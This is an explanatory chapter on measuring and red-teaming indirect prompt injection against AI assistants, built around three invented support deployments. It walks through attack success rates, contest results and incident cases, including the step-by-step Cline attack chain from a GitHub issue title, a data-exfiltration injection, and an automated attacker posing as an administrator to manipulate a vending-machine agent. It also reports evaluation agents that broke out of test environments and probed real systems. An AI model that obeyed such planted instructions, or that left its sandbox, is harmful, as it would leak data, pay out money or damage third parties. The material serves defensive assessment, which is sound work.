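TechRepublic reported in August that the older GPT-5.6 Luna had an attack success rate of 2.94% in OpenAI's indirect tests, which is lower than GPT-6 Luna's rate. But OpenAI describes both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as substantially more robust than their predecessors. The test may have changed between the two system cards, or TechRepublic's second-hand figure may be wrong.

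Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on who was attacking. Astra's failure rate is about one eighteenth of Sol's in OpenAI's test, but only about one third in Gray Swan's. The number of attempts explains little of this difference. If the 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test were independent, the results would correspond to failure rates per attempt of about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, still a ratio of only 3.5.

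Training is a more likely explanation. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections written by GPT-Red, and the model became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI extended the same approach for Astra. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks came from its public contests, so they are probably a better guide to what a stranger might send, although a fixed set of attacks will still miss new ones.

OpenAI's card does not say whether a person, a rule or another model judged the attacks in its own test. Gray Swan has described a strict rule for one of its contests, in which an attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user. In Deployment B, a customer's address that reaches an outsider has leaked even if the employee notices straight away, so the company would record some successes that Gray Swan would not.

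In that contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, but its rate for a single attempt was 4.7% in the Gray Swan test that The Decoder described. Most of the difference is probably because the contest counted every attempt, including clumsy or experimental ones, while the Gray Swan test used attacks already known to be strong.

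The highest rate in the contest was 8.5%, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-6 Astra is also listed at 8.5% in the table, but that figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts with selected attacks succeeds. The matching figures therefore don't show that the two models were equally easy to attack.

The results for Opus 4.8 are also hard to compare because the scenarios were different. An adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, which is higher than the 5.5% success rate after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's general test. The difference is only a rough sign of how much adaptation can raise the success rate.

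The type of product affects the success rate at least as much as the attacker does. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that injections against Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, clicking and typing as a person would, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A company that relied on the coding result when choosing the model to operate a browser would have badly underestimated the risk.

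To find out what causes such differences, a tester has to change one thing at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) sets out a method, based on a study of 14 models, that isolates individual variables and uses an adaptive attacker. The invented company could do the same on a small scale by testing Deployment B with two models, using the same emails, records and screen for both.

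### What a rate of zero means

In some current tests, no attacks succeed. For example, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. As a rule of thumb, if an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 129 scenarios, that is about 2.3%.

The rule applies only if future attacks resemble those in the test, and attackers have a strong incentive to try something different. Willison (2026) discusses an assistant built on Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. It had been instructed never to reveal passwords or run commands in response to an email. The rule would put the true success rate below 0.05%, but Willison points out that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that the next attacker will fail. He advises against any deployment in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

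That caution is sensible for Deployment C, but the lower success rate is still progress. An attack that succeeds once in 500 attempts takes far more effort than one that succeeds once in five, and it gives the company more chances to notice. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, an outsider would need about 330 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Limiting how many emails the assistant processes from each sender would therefore help much more than it does at a 20% rate, although an attacker could get around the limit by using many addresses.

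These figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, whose system card has its own section on prompt injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The assessor should use the system card for the exact model in the product.

### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate gives every successful attack the same weight. If 20% of injected emails redirect the model in each of the three deployments, sending 50 to each would produce about ten successes per deployment. In Deployment A, that means ten false summaries. In Deployment B, it could mean ten leaked addresses, or a leak of the whole customer database if one email can trigger a search that returns every customer. In Deployment C, ten refunds of £100 would cost £1,000.

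Separate rates for each type of harm are more informative than a single combined rate. OpenAI reports such rates for a test in which Astra does office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a policy telling the model when to ask the user for confirmation.

| Outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
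|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy barely changes the overall rate, but it cuts unauthorised transactions by more than a third, which would matter a great deal to a company running Deployment C. It does not reduce data leaks, the main danger in Deployment B.

Even a separate success rate for refunds would not reflect their size. Suppose a better model reduces the success rate in Deployment C from 20% to 5%, and the company, reassured, raises the refund limit from £100 to £1,000. If each successful attack obtains one refund at the limit, the average loss per malicious email rises from £20 to £50.

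## Red-teaming the whole system

In red-teaming, testers choose a harmful outcome, such as a refund paid to the wrong person, and try to cause it in the deployed product by any route within agreed limits, including routes that never involve the model. An attack success rate, by contrast, measures how often a known kind of attack gets through.

### Designing the test

Red-teaming starts from a harm identified in the threat model. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from the impact and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. In their experience at Microsoft, this is more likely to produce findings tied to real risks than starting from a list of attack techniques. They also consider people who cause harm unintentionally. In Deployment C, an honest customer who sends the same complaint twice might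 receive two refunds, which would cost the company as much as a theft.

Next, the testers set the attacker's starting access. If they allow too much, the product looks weaker than it is. In Gray Swan's contest with 464 participants, attackers could read the conversation leading up to their injection and knew which tool call to target. A real outsider would have to find these things out, so Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The testers also have to enforce the agreed access, because an automated attacker can otherwise "succeed" by editing something that no outsider could reach. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, allowed OpenAI's automated attacker to change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and used automatic checks to reject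 attacks that broke the rules.

The test copy should have the same model, system prompt, filters, permissions and spending limits as the live product. Its data and accounts should be fake and marked, so that anything that escapes is harmless and easy to trace.

To protect people outside the test, a written agreement has to name the permitted systems and the network has to block access to everything else. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had compromised real systems belonging to three organisations during security exercises. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In October, agents in another firm's evaluation probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff, although they reached no private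 data (Epoch AI, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*). Anthropic has since added a classifier that detects when a model tries to leave its test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

Finally, the testers decide what counts as success. It should be a change they can observe in the system, such as a record leaving it or a refund being issued, because the model's reply can be misleading. One exercise on Crucible, a public practice platform for attacking AI systems, put a chatbot in front of a database with a secret table. After 613 failed attempts by an automated attacker, the chatbot replied that the request was not permitted, and then printed the contents of the table. Crucible counted this as a success because the attacker had obtained the secret string, though an evaluator looking for a refusal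 would have recorded a 614th failure.

The definition of a successful attack can greatly change the measured success rate. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attack usually counted only if the agent also hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those met this condition, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of harmful actions met it, so the published rate of 0.5% corresponds to harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. The higher figures are more relevant to a company that would lose money whether or not the assistant disclosed the action.

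### A test plan for Deployment C

The invented company could fit its plan on one page.

| Item | What the plan specifies |
|---|---|
| Harms | A refund to someone who is not owed one; a customer's details reaching an outsider; an email in the company's name with an outsider's message |
| Starting access | The public support address and one ordinary customer account, with no inside knowledge |
| Test copy | The live configuration, 40,000 made-up customers with unique addresses, a payment system in test mode, and mailboxes the company controls |
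| Limits | Two testers for five days; no real customers; no connections beyond the company's own test servers; a named employee who can stop the test |
| Proof of success | An entry in the payment ledger, a marked address on the outside test server or in an outsider's mailbox, or a message in a third person's mailbox |
| Also recorded | Every email sent, the hours spent, all version numbers, blocked actions, and when staff first noticed something wrong |
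| Normal work | 50 genuine refund requests, mixed in with the attacks |

The test includes genuine requests because an assistant that refuses everything would pass the rest of it. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its automated attacker, points out that a model that does less is naturally harder to attack.

It also matters that the test database contains the full set of 40,000 records. If it held only ten made-up customers, a search that returned all ten would not show whether the live assistant could expose all 40,000 or would stop at some limit.

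Suppose the testers send 600 emails and the ledger shows nine wrongful refunds of £100 each. In five cases, the assistant told the sender that it had issued the refund. In the other four, it replied that it could not help, but the money went out anyway. In six further cases, it promised a refund that the payment system then rejected for exceeding the £100 limit. Someone counting successes from the replies would report 11, including six false ones, and miss four real ones.

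The six rejected refunds still belong in the report. Only the £100 limit prevented harm, and the company should know that before anyone proposes raising it.

The testers then look for causes. Suppose seven of the nine refunds went through because the assistant acted on a false claim that a manager had approved them, and two because the refund tool never checked whether the order had already been refunded. The second fault is an ordinary programming error that retraining the model would not fix. If the tool accepted only orders that qualified for a refund and paid only the card used for the purchase, an outsider would find it much harder to profit from either fault, even with a persuasive email.

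### Microsoft's lessons from 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots (AI assistants built into other software). About three quarters of the products therefore combined a model with other software.

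Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that testing has to cover the model together with the system around it. An attack that works on a bare model may fail in the finished product, and a test that ignores filters, databases and cloud services will miss weaknesses that attackers can use. In one operation, the testers first used prompt injections written in a language with little training data to find out which internal functions the application had. They then planted instructions in content that the model would read, which made it write a script calling those functions. When the application ran the script, private user data left the system. The testers wrote these injections by hand, and they report that simple techniques often work as well as attacks that require heavy computation and full access to the model.

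In another case, the vulnerability had little to do with the model. A product that used generative AI to process videos relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video tool. That version had a server-side request forgery flaw (CWE-918), which lets an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf. An attacker could exploit the flaw with a specially made video file to reach internal resources and gain higher privileges. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access.

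Developers could not have found this flaw by testing any list of prompts, or fixed it by improving the model. If the support assistant opened customers' attachments, its red team would need to test the software that opens them.

The paper does not show how common such cases are. The team chose the five case studies, and only the FFmpeg case is about conventional software security. The others cover harmful content, scams, users in distress and gender bias. The team does not report how many operations found a serious problem, or how many of those problems were in ordinary code.

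Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) draws on a year of testing agents in real deployments. VPN Central's *Microsoft Red Team Warns Agentic AI Systems Can Bypass Human Approval Controls* summarises the update's most serious finding, which is that human review can fail when an attacker divides a harmful goal into smaller steps. If the invented company added an approval step to Deployment C, the red team's test should therefore include the employee who approves refunds. An employee who would question a £400 refund might approve four £100 refunds on different days.

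### The 2025 public competition

Public contests show what a large number of motivated attackers can find. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a contest that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios, for prizes totalling $171,800. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them made an agent break its rules. Participants found successful attacks on every model.

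The agents had simulated tools and memory. In one example, a participant persuaded a medical assistant to open another patient's records. Some attacks came through the chat and others through outside content that the agents read.

| What the agent did wrong | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopted a conflicting objective | 7.0% | – |
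| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| **All** | **5.7%** | **27.1%** |

These rates are much higher than 62,000 out of 1.8 million (about 3.4%), probably because the paper divides successes by user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts.

Indirect attacks were most successful at causing data leaks and forbidden actions, the two outcomes that matter most in Deployment C. The size of the gap is less certain, because participants chose their own targets and methods. The judging may also have favoured the attackers. An automated judge decided first and human experts reviewed appeals, so participants had reason to contest only the errors that went against them.

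Models have improved considerably since then, but *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that at least one attack still succeeded against every model in Gray Swan's later contest. When Wallace and colleagues replayed that contest's human-written attacks against GPT-5.6, the only recorded success was a grading error. The old attacks are now useful mainly for checking that a known weakness has not returned.

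The contests have also moved closer to real products. In October 2026, Gray Swan launched one with $300,000 in prizes and sponsors including the AI developer Reflection. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the contest's targets as production agent harnesses, the software that real products use to run a model as an agent. The results will be more relevant to a company like the invented one than results from simulated tools, but they cannot cover that company's refund rules.

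### People and automated attackers

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of manual and automated attacks. It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges, most of which involved getting a model to reveal a secret. Users who worked entirely by hand eventually solved a challenge 47.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for those who used any automation. The rate was 76.9% for purely automated work and 63.1% for a mixture of automated and manual work.

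Much of this advantage may come from persistence. An automated session averaged about 470 attempts, while a manual one averaged eight. Users also chose when to automate, and those who could write an attack program were probably more skilled or more determined. Mulla and colleagues point out that people rarely automate a challenge they can solve in a few minutes, which helps explain why the median successful manual attack took 1.5 minutes and the median automated one took 11.6.

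The individual challenges suggest what each approach is good for. In the database challenge, half of the 22 or so users who automated their attacks succeeded, while none of the four or so who worked by hand did. Few people would have continued by hand through 613 failures. In another challenge, a user got the secret on the twelfth manual attempt by presenting the request as a guessing game, which depended more on the idea than on the number of attempts. Several challenges had only one or two automated successes, too few to support a detailed ranking by type of task.

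Crucible's automated attacks were mostly programs written by users. By 2026, AI agents could plan and run attacks themselves. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent that turned plain-language objectives into 674 attacks and 7,727 trials in about three hours, without human-written code. About 85% succeeded. The target was Meta's Llama Scout, a bare model, so the result is better evidence of the labour saved than of any product's security.

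GPT-Red's large lead over people in the later Gray Swan scenarios is stronger evidence, and the paper by Wallace and colleagues helps explain the lead. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched people when it had to write attacks without trying them on the target. It did much better when it could test and revise them, and GPT-Red, which had trained on that process, did better still. GPT-Red could also receive more detailed feedback than an outsider, including how likely the target was to produce each token.

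OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on a live product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. In the real system, it changed the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. All three are the kind of end state the company would look for in Deployment C. The attack used false information to suggest that the message came from a trusted administrator.

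AI agents have also become good at attacking ordinary networks. An attack on one of AISI's simulated company networks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2 December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest network AISI had built. A red team can therefore use agents to look for flaws like the one in FFmpeg as well as for prompt injections.

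People still seem better at deciding what to attack. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) finds that human testers can turn knowledge of a situation into an attack strategy, whereas agents can work with any interface but need detailed instructions about methods. GPT-Red needed less guidance than this finding suggests, although people still chose its three objectives and built its simulation. Wallace and colleagues say that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on human experts to judge results in specialised fields such as medicine.

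However, skilled human red-teamers are becoming harder to find. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer in the company's original arena was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacks on agents now take more technical knowledge to set up, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that fewer people are able and willing to do the work.

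For Deployment C, the company could divide the work accordingly. Someone who knows the refund process might notice that the assistant can send a refund to a card other than the one used for the purchase. An automated attacker could then try 500 ways of asking for such a refund, and repeat them whenever the model changes.

The number of successes is a poor measure of either kind of attacker. In the later Gray Swan contest, one participant submitted 63 successful attacks that differed by only a few words, so the organisers' removal of exact duplicates didn't catch them. They worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more attacks can leave them easier to hijack, and warns that many successes may be one attack repeated. *AutoPI* (2026) presents an automated search for substantially different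 attacks. The company's report should list two weaknesses and cite the nine refunds as evidence.

### Objections to red-teaming

Critics complain that nobody agrees on what red-teaming includes. A company can say it red-teamed a product whether it spent an afternoon typing rude questions or a month attacking the product's payment system. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry exercises and research papers and concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They propose questions for planning and reporting an exercise.

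Microsoft had the same problem with outside testers. Daniel Moore, one of its security engineers, says that without structured criteria Microsoft could not establish a test's scope, the severity of its findings or the quality of its coverage. Microsoft and the security firm NetSPI wrote a shared framework, which NetSPI has used in 28 tests that informed work on more than 70 products. The tests found 126 vulnerabilities, and Microsoft fixes and retests each one under its normal rules. This account comes from NetSPI's own marketing, which does not say how many of the 126 were serious. For the invented company, a completed one-page plan would meet most of this objection if the final report also lists what the testers did not try.

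A successful attack may also fail when repeated. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, and many failed. Testers can address this by saving the exact input and configuration, repeating each successful attack and reporting how often it works. The success rate also determines how many times they need to retest after a fix. Suppose an email obtained a refund in six of 20 repeats before a fix and in none of 20 afterwards. If the fix had done nothing and the true rate were still 30%, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%. If the email had worked only once in 20 repeats before the fix, 20 failures afterwards would be weak evidence that the fix worked, because an attack with a 5% success rate fails 20 times in a row about 36% of the time. The company would need about 60 failures in a row to bring that probability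 below 5%.

Test conditions are also artificial, which can make a system look more or less vulnerable than it is. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent that succeeds there might be caught in a real company. Wallace and colleagues say that their contest results overstate the success of real attackers because the test left out protections outside the model. A copy of a product can also look safer than the original, for example if it lacks the old customer comments through which an attacker could plant instructions. The vending machine exercise suggests practising on a copy first, then confirming the most important findings on the live system with accounts the company owns. Where live testing is too dangerous, the report should list the known differences between the copy and the live product.

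A failed attack does not prove that a product is safe either. When US and UK government testers wrote new attacks for an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the measured success rate rose from 11% to 81%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. The earlier attacks had missed most of the agent's weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that the work of securing AI systems will never be finished. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to make an attack cost more than it earns.

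The company can estimate that cost from its own test. If the two testers worked 80 hours between them to obtain £900, they earned about £11 an hour, too little to attract many skilled criminals. But most of those hours went into finding a method that worked. Once an attacker has an email that obtains £100 in six of 20 attempts, each further copy earns £30 on average and takes seconds to send.

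## Checking the rating against incidents and revising it

Severity scores and attack success rates estimate what attackers could do. To find out whether those estimates match real harm, an assessor has to compare them with records of actual attacks. Each kind of record leaves out a different part of the harm.

### What the records include and leave out

The strictest source is CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number and there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, so a listing is strong evidence of real attacks. A missing entry is much weaker evidence that a flaw has not been exploited. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) lists 12 exploited flaws in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, and only six of them are in CISA's catalogue. The researchers work for VulnCheck, a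 security firm that sells data on exploited flaws and so has a commercial interest in a longer list. But CISA later confirmed several of VulnCheck's entries, in one case 157 days after VulnCheck listed the flaw.

All 12 flaws have CVSS scores of 8.4 or higher, but a list of exploited flaws cannot show how many others with equally high scores were never exploited. A high score would be a good predictor of attacks if Langflow had 20 such flaws in total, but a poor one if it had 200. Within the list, the scores also do not predict which flaws CISA included in its catalogue. The flaw with the lowest score is in the catalogue, and two that score 9.8 are not.

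The catalogue cannot help with the invented company's own assistant, whose weakness to injected emails has no CVE number.

AI incident databases include harms without CVE numbers, but they depend on public reports. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026), on the coding tool Cline, draws on five. The researcher who found the flaw wrote one, Cline's developers wrote two, and security companies wrote the others. If the invented company discovered 40 fraudulent refunds, absorbed the £4,000 loss and told nobody, no database would record the fraud.

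Vendors' incident reports contain details that outsiders cannot get, such as server logs. However, the vendor chooses what to publish, and its first account can be wrong.

Bug bounties reward people for demonstrating an attack before anyone gets hurt, so they provide good evidence that an attack path exists but almost none about victims. The number of reports also depends on the rewards, the product's popularity with researchers, and whether the vendor accepts reports of AI flaws.

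### Langflow: rated critical and soon exploited

Langflow lets developers submit Python code for checking. Before version 1.3.0, the check did not require a login, and an attacker could write the code so that part of it ran during the check. MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), the official record of this flaw, appeared on 7 April 2025 and gives it a CVSS score of 9.8. VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited five days later, and CISA did the same on 5 May.

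Trend Micro's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248) Actively Exploited to Deliver Flodrix Botnet* describes one campaign. The attackers probably first collected the addresses of Langflow servers exposed to the internet. They broke in using already published attack code and ran commands to inspect the servers. One command printed the server's environment variables, which often contain database passwords and keys to outside services. The attackers then installed Flodrix, malware that can flood other people's websites with traffic.

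The high rating was right in this case, but no step in the attack involved a language model. CVSS was designed for flaws like this one, which works reliably, needs no account and gives the attacker full control of the server. The accurate rating here is therefore only weak evidence that CVSS scores for prompt injections are accurate.

The score also could not show what attackers would do with the access. Reiter and colleagues set up real but deliberately vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys and watched two attackers exploit various flaws. One had a working connection eight days after the decoy went online and later ran a program to collect credentials. The other mined cryptocurrency and switched off the system's audit log. If the invented company ran its assistant on Langflow, it could lose its customer database to the first attacker, while the second would mainly use up its computing time.

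Counts of attacks on decoys are easy to misread. TrendAI (2026) recorded 1,180 requests to the code-checking function from 70 addresses between May 2025 and July 2026. Three of those addresses sent 586 of the requests, so a few persistent attackers made about half the total. TrendAI also found that attacks on three different CVEs look identical in the traffic. Counts per CVE are therefore partly guesswork unless the analyst also knows which version the server was running and whether the attacker had a login session.

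This may also explain why CISA's catalogue entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), lists ransomware use as "unknown", although TrendAI mentions a ransomware campaign that used the same function.

### EchoLeak: rated critical with no known victims

Microsoft gave EchoLeak, the email attack on its Copilot assistant, a score of 9.3. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft said attackers did not access sensitive user data. When Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, they mean that the attack worked on a product in use, not that criminals used it.

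Researchers found EchoLeak, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, before anyone was known to have abused it, so the lack of known victims does not show that its 9.3 rating was too high. Attackers would have had much longer to exploit a similar flaw in software that customers update themselves, such as Langflow.

Microsoft is also the main source of evidence on whether anyone was affected, because nothing in the attack would have looked unusual to a customer. An assessor citing the case should therefore write "no known victims" rather than "no victims".

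### Cline: rated low, with thousands of downloads

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a bot that used Anthropic's Claude to sort issues, the problem reports users file on GitHub. The bot put each issue's title into its prompt and could run system commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue.

The researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, traced an attack path from an issue title to Cline's official releases:

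1. The title tells Claude to install a package, which runs the attacker's code on the machine where the bot works.
2. That code fills a shared cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub automatically deletes the older, legitimate files to make room.
3. The code puts altered files in their place.
4. A separate job that publishes a test version of Cline every night loads the altered files, which steal its publishing tokens. These tokens work like passwords, and they could publish the normal version too.

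The bot had few permissions. It could read Cline's code and edit issues, but not change the code. An inventory of the bot alone would not have shown the danger, which came from the cache the bot shared with the nightly job.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no useful answer in 39 days, and published it on 9 February. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the developers removed the bot within 30 minutes of publication and began replacing the tokens. They deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line version. The management page they checked showed no active tokens, but it did not display the exposed one. On 10 February, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials. Khan passed the message on, and Cline replied that it had revoked every token.

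On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant that can run commands on its owner's computer. The release was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline normally gets about 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours, so this is close to normal traffic. The number of people affected is probably lower than the headline suggests, because automated systems also download packages and one person can download the same package twice.

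It is not certain how the attacker obtained the token. Khan found signs of a poisoned cache in Cline's nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February and considers the bot the most obvious way in, but did not prove that the attacker used it.

OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which reproduces the GitHub advisory, rates the release as low severity, while Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting cline package, versions =2.3.0* (2026) rates it as critical. The low rating fairly describes what the release did, since the payload, OpenClaw, is legitimate software and Cline found no sign that anyone's data had leaked. The critical rating describes what the person holding the token could have done, because they could have run any program on thousands of developers' computers. The harm was small because of the payload the attacker chose, and assessors should not count on attackers choosing one like it.

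The second rating is more useful for deciding how quickly to act, but it came too late. The bot's flaw had no public rating during the 39 days when a fix would have prevented the attack. Snyk also lists no CVE number for the release, so an assessor who checked only CISA's catalogue would miss the case.

### The July 2026 attacks: demonstrated in research

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams each broke AI agents in a different way within about ten days. One team, Manifold Security, attacked Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can read its user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The extension waits for a click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that a person had clicked, so another extension in the same browser could forge the click with six lines of code.

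Manifold rates the flaw as high by default and critical if the user has turned on "Act without asking", because Claude then reads the data silently. The code is the same in both cases, so the rating depends on one setting, much as the rating of an injected email depends on whether the company uses Deployment A or C.

The demonstration proves that the attack works, but not that anyone has used it. Unlike an email attack, it also requires the victim to install a malicious extension first. An assessor should not count the demonstration as an incident, but should not ignore it either, because Cline's flaw was also only a research finding on 9 February, eight days before the unauthorised release. A sensible response to a new demonstration is to check whether the same path exists in the company's own product.

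### Do criminals use indirect prompt injection?

Criminals are at least preparing to use prompt injection. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security firm Proofpoint has seen criminals develop, refine and advertise tools for it on closed forums, some of them by subscription. The adverts are evidence of demand, but they don't show that any attack has succeeded, and criminals also sell each other tools that do not work. Proofpoint sells protection against these attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

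Malicious web pages provide more direct evidence. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of pages, for known injection patterns. Many matches came from research papers and articles about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms, according to SecurityWeek. The remaining pages included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, tricks to influence search results, and some real attacks.

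Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026) quotes Google's finding that the malicious category of prompt injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Some pages contained instructions for visiting agents to delete every file on the user's computer. Google thought these simple instructions were unlikely to work and found little sign of the advanced methods that researchers publish.

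This study probably understates the threat to a support mailbox, because a search for known patterns misses new ones, Google deferred social media to a later study, and a web archive contains no private email. The published evidence indicates that people outside research are trying indirect injection and that most of the attempts on public web pages are crude, but nobody knows how many succeed. This is enough to raise the estimated likelihood of an attack on the invented company, but not the estimated severity.

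### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

OWASP also had to weigh expert opinion against an incomplete record when it wrote the 2026 edition of its list of ten main risks for language-model applications. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, but the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says the new one draws on thousands of real incidents as well.

ReversingLabs (2026) reports that the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote then counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. The project's leaders wanted the incident data to be able to change a risk's rank when it differed widely from the vote, but did not want one year of noisy data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners.

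Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes where the vote and the incidents agreed and where they did not.

| Risk | Practitioners' vote | Incidents | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | High | High | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | High | High | 6 | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 9 | 7 |

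OWASP explains the first row by saying that teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). That is plausible, but the count alone cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried or victims did not notice.

Another likely reason is that records often describe the result of an attack but not how it began. The AI Incident Database mentions prompt injection in its Cline entry, but Snyk classes the same event as malicious code in a package, and the GitHub advisory gives no class of weakness. A classifier that read either the Snyk or the GitHub record would probably file the case under supply chain risk. OWASP was therefore right not to let the incidents determine prompt injection's rank, though the 75% weight is still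 a judgement, and a different weight could have changed the order.

The high count for misinformation is also biased, because databases of AI harms include many mistakes that no attacker caused. It is still relevant to Deployment A, because wrong answers that people or software act on are among the most frequently recorded failures, yet Microsoft's severity scale gives A's false summary no security rating. The company should take A's problem more seriously than the scale suggests, whether an attacker or the model's own error caused the false summary.

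OWASP's list ranks risks across the whole industry. It would put prompt injection first for A, B and C alike, so a company cannot use it to rank its own products.

### Writing the impact statement

The assessor can now summarize the results in a short impact statement that a manager can use without reading the whole assessment. The statement gives the attack path, its preconditions, the measured success, the worst credible harm and the assessor's confidence.

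The worst credible harm is the largest loss for which every step has either worked in a test or happened in a similar real system. This excludes purely imagined harms, but it can also make a poorly tested product look safe. A separate confidence entry therefore covers how good the evidence is and which parts are guesses.

| | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Path** | Hidden text in an email falsifies the summary, and an employee acts on it | Hidden text triggers a record search, and an image address carries the result to an outsider | As B, but the text can also trigger a refund or an email to someone else |
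| **Preconditions** | The employee relies on the summary | The screen loads outside images | For refunds, an ordinary customer account |
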